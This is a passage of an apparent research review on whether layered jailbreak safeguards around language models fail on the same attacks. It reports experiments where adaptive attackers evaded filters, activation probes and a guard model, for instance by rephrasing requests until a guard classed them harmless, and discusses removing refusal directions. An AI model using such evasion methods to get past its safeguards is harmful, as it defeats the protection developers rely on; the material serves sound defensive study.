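In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a much wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and five languages. Programs by different models varied more in which tests they failed, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Using another company's model therefore seems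 to help only partly.

The same problem could arise when one AI system checks another's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Ghanem hypothesises that two fully independent organisations may still have the same blind spots because they use the same model or models trained on similar data, and proposes a way to test this.

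### When an attacker chooses the cases

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that each input is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for a reactor that occasionally overheats, but much less so when the inputs come from an attacker, who can look for requests that the system handles badly and send more of them.

In the example of uneven difficulty, hard requests made up a fifth of the total and the joint miss rate was 3.6%. An attacker who learned to recognise hard requests could send only those. Each layer would then miss 42% of them, and 17.6% would get past both, almost five times the earlier rate. Phi would fall to 0 because every request would now be equally hard, so the layers would look more independent even though the stack protected less. A low phi measured only on difficult attacks should therefore give a developer little reassurance.

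Layers with separate weaknesses hold up better. In the example where each layer had its own hard fifth of requests, an attacker who concentrated on one layer's hard requests would still face another layer that missed only 2% of them, so 0.84% would get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will try or when an attempt will succeed. They accept that a success changes the situation, since intruders may then exploit the hole intensively until someone fixes it. The value of redundancy depends on the kind of attack. Each extra server adds about as much work for an attacker as the first if each has a separate password to guess, but very little if all the servers contain the same back door.

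Their main practical advice is to test each intrusion detector, which monitors computers and networks for hostile activity, on separate types of attack and under different conditions, such as heavy network traffic. An overall average is less useful because it depends on the mixture of attacks, which attackers control. If at least one of two detectors performs about equally well on all attacks of a given type, multiplying the two miss rates for that type gives a fair estimate of how often both detectors miss it. A developer can then look for detectors that are weak against different types.

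## Do safeguards around the same model miss the same attacks?

Littlewood and Strigini advised developers to look for detectors that are weak against different types of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether language-model safeguards differ in this way by putting seven of them around one model and attacking each separately. Six of the seven failed on largely the same harmful requests. But the overlap was about as large between repeated attacks on the model with no safeguard, and four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect.

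### Seven safeguards around one model

The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small, freely downloadable model from 2023 with weak safety training. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that lists 100 goals an attacker might have and 100 harmless requests that resemble them. An attacker can pursue the same goal with many different prompts, which are the wordings used to ask for it.

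For each goal, an automated attacker searched for a prompt that would get a harmful answer. It adapted its prompts to the safeguard in place and also attacked the model with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard. The attack success rate below is the share of those attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success rate |
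|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers or refuses by itself | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing a stretch of improbable text | 72% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with odd surface features, without using a neural network | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the model's activations at layer 8 | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the model's activations at layer 16 | 73% |
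| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that makes the model more inclined to refuse | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Slightly alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority, refusing or answering | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model with 8 billion parameters to classify requests | 3% |

Only the guard model stopped most attacks, and a different kind of attack got past it far more often. The perturbation aggregator reduced the attack success rate by a small but statistically clear amount. The other five safeguards left the rate within the margin of error for the undefended model. The two rates of 75% are not evidence that a safeguard helped the attacker, because the attacker searched longer against defended models than against the undefended one.

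The two filters and the two probes score each prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each threshold to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, so the results only show what these safeguards detect at those thresholds.

After each search, another language model graded the answers against a rubric. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave this grader the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so they had it judge every distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict. The grader also refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers. A second model graded those and found 167 of them harmful. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered most of the success rates by seven to nine percentage points.

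### Same goal, same prompt, same stack

"Failing together" can mean three different things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measure each one separately.

Shared vulnerability by goal compares safeguards that the attacker targeted one at a time. Two safeguards share a vulnerability if the attacker found prompts that achieved the same goal against both, even if the prompts differed.

Shared failure on the same prompt is a stricter measure, because a single prompt has to get past both safeguards. The identity that links phi to the joint miss rate uses this measure.

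The failure rate of the combined safeguards is the share of goals the attacker achieves when all the layers run together and the attacker can adapt to the combination.

Two filters can fail on the same harmful goals without failing on the same prompts. Suppose one filter blocks every prompt in French and another blocks every prompt in English. The model will help with five harmful goals in either language and refuses five others in both. An attacker who faces only the first filter can achieve the first five goals by writing in English, and one who faces only the second can achieve the same five by writing in French. The filters therefore fail on the same goals, and phi calculated by goal is 1. But each of the ten prompts that worked gets past one filter and is blocked by the other, so phi across those prompts is −1. Using both filters together would stop every attack in either language.

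Tests can also underestimate shared weaknesses. Two safeguards may rarely miss the same prompt in a collection written to beat each one separately, but an attacker who faces both may still find a prompt that gets past them. Testing for this requires attacking the combined safeguards.

### The same goals succeed with or without safeguards

The seven safeguards form 21 pairs. In the 15 pairs without the guard model, the phi coefficient between the two safeguards' failures across goals ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The two probes had the highest value. The attacker beat both probes on 67% of goals, compared with about 55% expected if they had failed independently at the same rates.

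These numbers could reflect differences in how hard the goals are, as well as a substantial weakness that the safeguards share. Because some goals are easier to achieve than others, two attacks on the same undefended model should succeed on many of the same goals, though not all, since the attacker relies partly on chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap by comparing their three runs on the undefended model with each other. The three pairs had phi values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62.

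No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the undefended level of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs were above it and ten were below, and the largest excess was 0.026, much less than the spread between the three undefended comparisons. The count is also fragile, because no pair was above the undefended level after two runs, and the third run lowered that level enough to leave five above it.

Much of the agreement between safeguards comes from some goals being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software versions. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easy each goal was by its success rate against the undefended model. Adjusting for this lowered the average phi in the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which safeguards fail independently among goals of equal difficulty. It predicts an average phi of 0.487 from difficulty alone, or 83% of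 the observed value. The adjustment probably removes too little, because three runs give only a rough measure of a goal's difficulty. Neither percentage is fixed, and on a model with stronger safety training the drop was 34%.

The safeguards are still not independent, because phi was near 0.6 rather than near 0. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore underestimate how often the attacker can beat both on the same goal, whether because they share a flaw or because some goals are easy.

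The result also doesn't show that the safeguards share a mechanism, such as reliance on the same words or internal features. Two runs with no safeguard agreed just as much, and they had no safeguard mechanism to share. A shared mechanism could still exist but be too weak for this experiment to detect. To look for one, a researcher would have to change the protected model while keeping the safeguards the same. If the safeguards fail together because they depend on one weakly aligned model, giving that model deeper safety training should lower the correlation.

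The undefended runs also show how high phi could have gone. Repeating the same attack on the undefended model gave results that agreed at a phi of only 0.62, because chance affects each search separately. Even two safeguards with identical weaknesses would therefore score around 0.6. The measured values are close to what we would expect if the safeguards in each of the 15 pairs shared nearly all their vulnerable goals, so they don't support the hope that different mechanisms protect different goals.

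In an earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) ran each attack once, found phi values between 0.30 and 0.75, and argued that the safeguards were correlated because they all protect the same model. According to the revised version, the earlier searches had used the same stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that never blocked anything would replay the same search and appear to fail together, whatever their mechanisms. After the revision gave each search its own seed and added the repeated attacks on the bare model, the shared-model explanation no longer had clear support.

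Even in the earlier version, the evidence for a shared mechanism was unstable. Some pairs remained correlated after Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but the set of pairs changed when the researchers regraded the answers or reset the thresholds. Yang later applied the same kind of adjustment to safeguards for AI agents and also could not identify the cause of their shared failures.

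The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower phi values, from 0.01 to 0.11. These values are not evidence that the guard model's weaknesses are very different from the others', because unequal miss rates limit how high phi can be. The guard model misses 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter misses 72%, which caps phi for that pair at about 0.11, the value observed. The guard model is valuable here because of its low miss rate.

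### Four safeguards that changed almost nothing

To measure failure on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one run of all eight searches, seven against safeguards and one against the undefended model. Each search had 100 goals, which gave 800 prompts. They sent every prompt to every safeguard and to the undefended model. The last column below is the phi coefficient between harmful answers with the safeguard and harmful answers without it.

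| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Undefended model's own answer returned | Harmful answers | Phi with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
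| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Users would have received the undefended model's answer in all 800 cases, so the comparison was between the undefended model and itself. The phi therefore doesn't show that improbable text and layer-8 activations have anything in common.

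This is why the test has to include the undefended model. If a safeguard returns the bare model's answer to every prompt, its phi with any other safeguard equals that other safeguard's phi with the bare model. In the 18 of 21 pairs that included at most one of the priming prompt, the aggregator and the guard model, the lower of the two values in the last column predicted the pair's phi to within 0.04. The pairwise numbers therefore mostly reflected how active each safeguard was at its chosen threshold, and were little evidence of how similar the mechanisms were.

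The inactive safeguards also explain much of the result by goal. Attacking a safeguard that leaves the model's answers unchanged is effectively attacking the undefended model again with a new random seed. The failures of two such safeguards should therefore agree about as well as those of two undefended runs, which is roughly what Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

A safeguard that does nothing against one attack can still stop another. In a separate test, the same likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older attack that leaves unnatural text in them. The adaptive attacker's prompts were fluent, so the filter did not detect them. A developer who tested only the older attack would have seen the filter block every prompt and missed this weakness.

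A low phi with the undefended model also needs careful reading, because a safeguard can change results without improving them. The refusal-priming prompt altered nearly every answer but lowered the share of harmful answers only from 73.5% to 71.3%. The published figures imply that it prevented about 66 harmful answers, while about 48 prompts that had failed against the bare model succeeded with the priming text. Some of these changes are noise, because about 6% of answers differed when Alotaibi and Ahmed reran the same prompt with the same settings. A developer who picked this safeguard for its low correlation would still have gained very little protection.

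The shared prompts can also be used to check whether attacks transfer from one safeguard to another. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were written to beat and 69.5% of the time against the others. The simpler explanation for this small gap is that most of the safeguards gave the attacker nothing to adapt to, although researchers often read such a gap as evidence that one attack defeats many defences.

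### A probe that worked until the attacker adapted

The middle-layer probe is the most instructive of the four because it was good at detecting undisguised harmful requests. On the benchmark's plain prompts, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful ones and had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

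The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the attacker had adapted to it. These prompts scored 66 points lower on average than the plain versions of the same goals. The highest-scoring one reached −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have blocked any of them.

An AUROC of 0.93 can't be used to predict this, because it measures performance only on the test prompts. It is also a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch only about 40% of harmful prompts at a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless ones. The probe caught 89% because its threshold also blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but the benchmark's harmless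 requests resemble the harmful ones.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also found that probes can rank prompts equally well but catch different numbers of attacks at a strict threshold. They tested probes on 13 collections of prompts, each time leaving the tested collection out of the training data. Adding a short instruction that asked the model to classify the user's message improved ranking, measured by AUROC, by up to four percentage points. On two of their three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" gave as high an AUROC as "malicious" and "benign". But the probes caught more attacks with the meaningful labels at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

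Attackers can evade probes, perhaps partly because probes learn how harmful requests usually look, and an attacker can change the wording of a request without changing its goal. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed comparably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open models and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test whether their attacker beat the probe by changing the wording, but their early-layer probe had a related problem. It distinguished two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from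 harmless ones (0.64), so it had largely learned to recognise topics. The two probes' phi of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Improved probes miss fewer known attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that flag cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The figures are the shares of harmful prompts each detector missed.

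| Detector | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Requests rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 14% | 70% | 48% |
| Improved probe | 9% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 9% | 9% | 21% |

The improved probe caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed four in ten of the rewritten requests. Another model had rewritten each request once, without feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could adapt to the probe might evade it more often.

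Anthropic's results are more favourable to probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. It performed nearly as well as a small separate classifier on jailbreaks from past testing, and its scores correlated less with that classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Those jailbreaks were also fixed in advance, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every probe behaves like the ones on Vicuna.

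### An old model, single prompts and noisy grades

Vicuna-7B is very small and poorly defended by the standards of 2026, and its weak safety training is part of why the experiment had so many successful attacks to analyse. The study used one benchmark and single prompts, without long conversations, agents or prompt injection. The comparison on shared prompts comes from one run, so nobody knows how much its figures would vary across runs. The phi values depend on the model, so a developer can't assume they hold for a commercial stack. The warning about inactive safeguards still applies to other models, because any test of overlap can confuse two safeguards that share a weakness with two that do nothing.

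Results in this field are also uncertain because the same attack can look weak or strong depending on the grader. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same answers to three language-model graders, which identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. In a check on each of Alotaibi and Ahmed's runs, their two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of the answers. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automated grades, and judged 494 harmful, while the automated grader judged 402 harmful.

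The main result by goal held when human labels replaced the automated ones. Attack success rose by at most six percentage points for any safeguard. Agreement between undefended runs fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded that level. Repeated grades were also much more consistent than repeated attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed split one run's repeated grades into two sets, the phi between them averaged 0.93, so most of the noise came from the attacker's search rather than the grading.

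A harder limit is that this method works only for safeguards that fail fairly often. The guard model let through only about three goals in 100, so one or two goals were enough to change its phi between repeated runs, which was 0.66 in two comparisons and 0.31 in the third. If two layers each missed 1% of goals, with a phi of 0.4 between them, a tester would need about 2,500 goals to expect even ten that both layers missed.

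## Can a stack's strength be predicted from tests of its layers?

Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled their safeguards into stacks and attacked each stack as a whole. The text filters came first, then the probes and the guard model, and finally the priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator, which change how the model answers. An attack had to get past every layer, and the attacker could adapt its prompts to the whole stack.

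To avoid that work, a developer could estimate a stack's strength by testing each layer separately and counting the goals that the attacker achieved against every layer. Unlike multiplying the layers' attack success rates, this accounts for correlation. The table compares the estimated attack success rates with those Alotaibi and Ahmed measured in three runs of 100 goals each.

| Protected model and stack | Best layer alone | Estimate from separate tests | Whole stack attacked |
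|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Vicuna, likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Vicuna, middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Vicuna, token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama-2, six layers without the guard model | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

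Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates on Vicuna would have given about 14%, so the estimate of 47% was much closer to the measured rate, though still too low. Adding the other five layers to the aggregator, the best of the six, lowered attack success by 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 implied by the separate tests.

None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger layer did alone. This is not very surprising, because the aggregator was the only safeguard in those pairs that had clearly reduced attack success by itself. The seven-layer stack is a weak test of the estimate, because the guard model stopped almost every attack. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of similar size with stronger safety training, no attack on the full stack succeeded in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat that result as a limit of their search budget rather than a miss rate of zero.

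### Interaction between layers, or luck in the search?

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimate and measurement to interactions between layers when they run together. Chance could explain much of the gap, perhaps all of it. The estimate counts a goal only if the attacker succeeded in a separate search against every layer, and each search depends partly on chance. But an attack on the assembled stack needs only one successful search.

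The undefended model shows how large this effect can be. The attack succeeded on Vicuna 74% of the time, and the outcomes of repeated runs had a phi correlation of 0.62. The identity for joint miss rates implies that two runs would both succeed on about 67% of goals. A tester who mistook those runs for tests of two safeguards would predict 67% and measure 74%, a 7-point gap even though the model had no safeguards that could interact. The gaps for the four real pairs were similar, at 7 to 9 points.

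Estimating how often six runs would all succeed requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between goals. With a beta distribution fitted to the same two numbers, six undefended runs would all succeed on about 56% of goals, 18 percentage points below the success rate of a single run. The gap for the six-layer stack was 10 points. On Llama-2, where repeated searches agreed much less, the same calculation predicts that six undefended runs would all succeed on about 1% of goals, compared with 15% for a single run.

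The estimate made the stack look safer than it was in all six comparisons where attacks succeeded often enough to tell. That makes it a poor guide whatever the cause, but these experiments don't establish that the layers weakened one another. The estimate could also make a different stack look less safe than it is, as it would with the two filters that block French and English prompts.

### Layers that change what later layers receive

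Some layers change the next layer's input. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the aggregator votes on answers that the priming prompt has influenced, but in its separate test it voted on answers the model gave without that prompt. The separate test therefore measured the aggregator under different conditions from those in the stack. Reordering the same layers would also create a different system.

Safeguards for AI agents give clearer evidence of interference. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examines stacks of defences against prompt injection, in which one defence can destroy information that another needs. For example, paraphrasing the input changes wording that a different defence relies on. A defence can also corrupt file identifiers or delete boundaries that another has inserted into the text. With four defences in place, the agent completed only 5% of its harmless tasks. Of the 38 failures, 30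 came from blocks that compounded or from refusals and rewrites that an earlier defence had caused. Adapters that preserved the needed information between layers raised the completion rate to 35%.

Those failures concern harmless work, but losing information could also help an attacker. If a boundary marks which text came from an untrusted web page, deleting the boundary may make an instruction hidden on that page more effective.

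Interference can also invalidate the test. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers wrapped four defences around an agent's stored memories to protect it from false entries an attacker might plant. The wrapping cut off access to the store for the component that ranks memories by relevance, and that component failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the problem before the runs they reported. They point out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

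Changes to the model can conflict too. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) reports that applying one defence to a model after another can bring back a risk that the earlier defence had reduced, usually without much loss of general ability. These conflicts are hard to predict. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine-learning systems, describes a case in which researchers predicted that two defences would not interfere, but found in experiments that they did.

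### A different attacker reversed the ranking

The stack results all come from an attacker that recombined sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and put them before the harmful request. Alotaibi and Ahmed retested the individual safeguards with a rewriting attacker, a language model that revised its prompt based on the protected model's replies. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the recombining attacker.

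| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the recombining attacker | Success of the rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

With a thirtieth of the search budget, the rewriting attacker did worse than the recombining attacker in every row except the guard model's, where its success rate was six times as high. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the recombining attacker left the request intact, and the guard model recognised the resulting prompt as a jailbreak. The rewriting attacker rephrased the request until the guard model classified it as harmless, which took only a few tries.

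The guard model was hardly better than no safeguard against the rewriting attacker. The priming prompt, which had made no difference to the recombining attacker, cut the rewriting attacker's success by two-thirds. A developer who had tested with only the recombining attacker would have kept the guard model, discarded the priming prompt and greatly underestimated the misses the rewriting attacker could cause. The priming prompt's 7% may not hold either, since a longer search could find more ways past it.

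The correlations also changed with the attacker. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 under the recombining attacker and from 0.03 to 0.33 under the rewriting one. Agreement between repeated attacks on the undefended model also fell, from 0.62 to 0.30. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that undefended level under either attacker, so this conclusion is more reliable than any of the individual phi values.

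Other comparisons also show that a safeguard's rank depends on the attack. Luo and Han cite two earlier studies, one with 19 attacks and one with nine, and neither found a defence that was best against every attack.

### The same layers around a different model

A layer that protects one model can fail to protect another. Alotaibi and Ahmed retested the prompts that had been most effective against undefended Vicuna, and adding the aggregator lowered attack success from 76% to 54%. In the equivalent test on Llama-2, attack success was 15% without the aggregator and 17% with it. On prompts the attacker had adapted to the aggregator, it was 42% without the aggregator and 53% with it, a difference that may be due to chance.

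The aggregator works only if small alterations to a prompt break the attack and make the model refuse. If a model's refusals are also fragile, the alterations may turn them into answers, giving the attacker a majority. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider this a possible explanation for the Llama-2 results but have not isolated its effect.

The number of prompts a layer blocks can be equally misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts that the searches against Llama-2 produced, compared with 30 of 800 on Vicuna. But nearly all of the 514 would have failed anyway, so the phi between harmful answers with and without the probe was 0.97. The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer prompts, 295, but many of them would have succeeded. It had blocked only seven on Vicuna. Because this filter doesn't use the model, the difference came from the attacker producing different prompts against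 Llama-2.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a figure for strength or diversity applies only to a particular combination of stack, attacker and protected model. A developer who replaces the model needs to repeat the tests even if every filter stays the same.

Test results for commercial systems also depend on the attacker's methods and access. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes an automated toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, but its testers could see the classifiers' labels.

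### Is correlation irrelevant against an intelligent attacker?

Dung and Mai want researchers to study which safety techniques fail under the same conditions. One objection is that this borrows too much from fields without an intelligent opponent. An attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions in which layers that normally fail separately all fail at once, so the correlation between their failures in ordinary conditions is irrelevant.

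OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a government that knows of unpublished software flaws, and one highly secure layer would be better. Extra layers also make the system harder to understand and give the attacker more interactions between layers to exploit.

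He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied three combined defences for image classifiers, two of them built from components designed to work together. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with only small changes to the images. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a language-model pipeline that stopped every baseline attack on one dataset but failed in 71% of cases when they attacked it as a whole.

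The objection therefore holds for correlations measured on a fixed set of prompts. But an attacker can change which prompts arrive, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting every estimate of diversity with the attacker used to measure it, and treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit.

Correlation still matters, because an attacker can succeed only if some prompt beats every layer, and the rarer such prompts are, the longer they take to find. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) measure security by the effort an attack requires, much as engineers measure reliability by the time to failure. In their model of a motor controller with three encrypted channels, separate keys could substantially increase the attacker's work but did not remedy a serious flaw in the encryption.

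OscarD acknowledges that layers can also be worth having if they only delay an attacker, make attacks harder or warn the defender. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes monitoring and incident response in defence in depth, alongside safeguards that block attacks.

Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that the developer notices and permanently bans the attacker. If 1% of attempts get past every layer, and attempts are independent, the attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding before being banned. If correlation between the layers raises that 1% to 4.6%, the attacker's chance rises to 71%. Without detection, a patient attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. Detection makes the correlation between blocking layers matter more, because each extra attempt an attacker needs gives the developer another chance to catch them.

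The money and expert effort needed to attack real systems vary widely. With FAR.AI's toolkit, it cost only $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Neither comparison shows how much layering contributed, since the systems differ in many other ways. FAR.AI's dollar figures are also for a low-effort attacker using its own tools, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

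Developers can estimate risk from such measurements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project, then comparing the total with the time attackers are willing to spend. A layer that every attacker could eventually get past still reduces the estimated risk if some give up first.

This argument for imperfect layers is weakest when attackers can practise unobserved, for instance on a copy of the safeguards, or can easily replace a banned account. It is also weaker when the attacker is a highly capable AI system, which OscarD considers one of the main cases. Such a system might need few attempts, leaving few failures for a defender to detect.

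## Do training and steering fail together with the classifiers around them?

Safety training changes a model's weights, steering alters its activations, and probes read those activations, so all three depend on the same network. A guard model is a separate network. There is only patchy evidence that, as this would suggest, training, steering and probes miss the same attacks and a guard model misses different ones.

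### Why safeguards inside one model might fail together

Safety training seems to affect mainly the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer, according to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite. If an attacker can get the model to begin with "Sure, here is", it may well go on to give the rest of the answer. The recombining attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments relied on this, scoring each prompt by how likely the model was to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected this weakness to make safeguards fail together, because a prompt that changes how the answer begins might also mislead a probe on the same model.

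The model's internal representation of refusal may be another weak point. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether a model refused. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety. If training produces this direction and a probe detects it, an attack that weakens the direction would get past both, though steering that adds more of it might still restore the refusal.

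Later work has partly corrected the single-direction account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found whole regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to assist with a crime or declining a task the model cannot do. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, removing any one of them turned at most 14% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% into answers, so the different kinds of refusal share a component that an attacker could target.

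Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found different directions for the two and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A probe for harmfulness could then catch harmful requests that training misses, but the probe on Vicuna detected most plain harmful requests and none of the adapted ones.

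Probes and steering may also depend on different directions. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested steering AI agents away from obeying instructions that attackers had hidden in web pages and emails. One direction cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, as a good probe would, but steering along it barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 30.3% to 29.9%. The direction apparently reflected the model's decision without causing it.

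A guard model avoids any weakness in the protected model's weights. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model blocked 96% to 98% of prompts in each of three types of attack, and the rates were the same for Vicuna and Llama-2 because it runs independently of the model it protects. Their middle-layer probe blocked none of the adaptive attacker's prompts on Vicuna and about half on Llama-2. A guard model can still fail on the same request as the protected model, because a well-disguised request can look harmless to both and a developer may have trained them on similar data.

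### What stronger safety training changed

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that if a weakly trained model causes the correlation, deeper safety training would lower it. They did not design their study to test this, but the closest they come is repeating the experiment on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. The correlations below are for harmful goals, with the attacker adapting to each safeguard separately.

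| | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no safeguard | 74% | 15% |
| Phi between repeated attacks with no safeguard | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Average phi between safeguards, 15 pairs without the guard model | 0.585 | 0.285 |
| The same, adjusted for the difficulty of the goals | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Share of the correlation that difficulty explains | 71% | 34% |

The average correlation between safeguards halved, as predicted. But the correlation between repeated attacks on the bare model, which has no safeguards, also halved. The correlation that remained after adjusting for difficulty, where a shared weakness would show up, did not fall at all. Taken at face value, these results are slight evidence against the idea that a weakly trained model causes the joint failures.

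The figures are too noisy to settle the question. With only about 15 successes per 100 goals, a few goals can change phi a lot, and the three estimates for the undefended Llama-2 were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. No pair of safeguards had a phi above the undefended level after two runs, but eight of the 21 pairs did after the third, none by more than the spread between those three estimates. The two models also differ in more than their safety training, and each needed its own probes.

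Llama-2 gives clearer evidence about training and probes. The middle-layer probe blocked most of the shared prompts, but the model's training had already defeated nearly all of those attacks. In one run of the adaptive attack, the attacker found prompts that got past the probe for 52 of the 100 goals. The undefended model had given a harmful answer for only one of the other 48. The number of blocked prompts therefore overstates how much protection the probe added to the training.

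Some safeguards depend on training more directly. The perturbation aggregator, which helped on Vicuna but not on Llama-2, works only if the model refuses the altered attacks. When the attacker adapted to the aggregator, Llama-2 refused only 4 of 100 prompts, compared with 70 of the prompts written for the bare model. The prompts differed, so the aggregator may not have caused the whole drop, but the drop is consistent with the suspicion that the aggregator's random changes were breaking the model's refusals. The aggregator still stopped every attempt on Llama-2 that used an older attack, which adds a fixed string of odd text.

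### What steering gains and costs

The simplest way to steer a model towards refusal is to add a refusal direction r to its activations h while it processes every request:

h′ = h + λr

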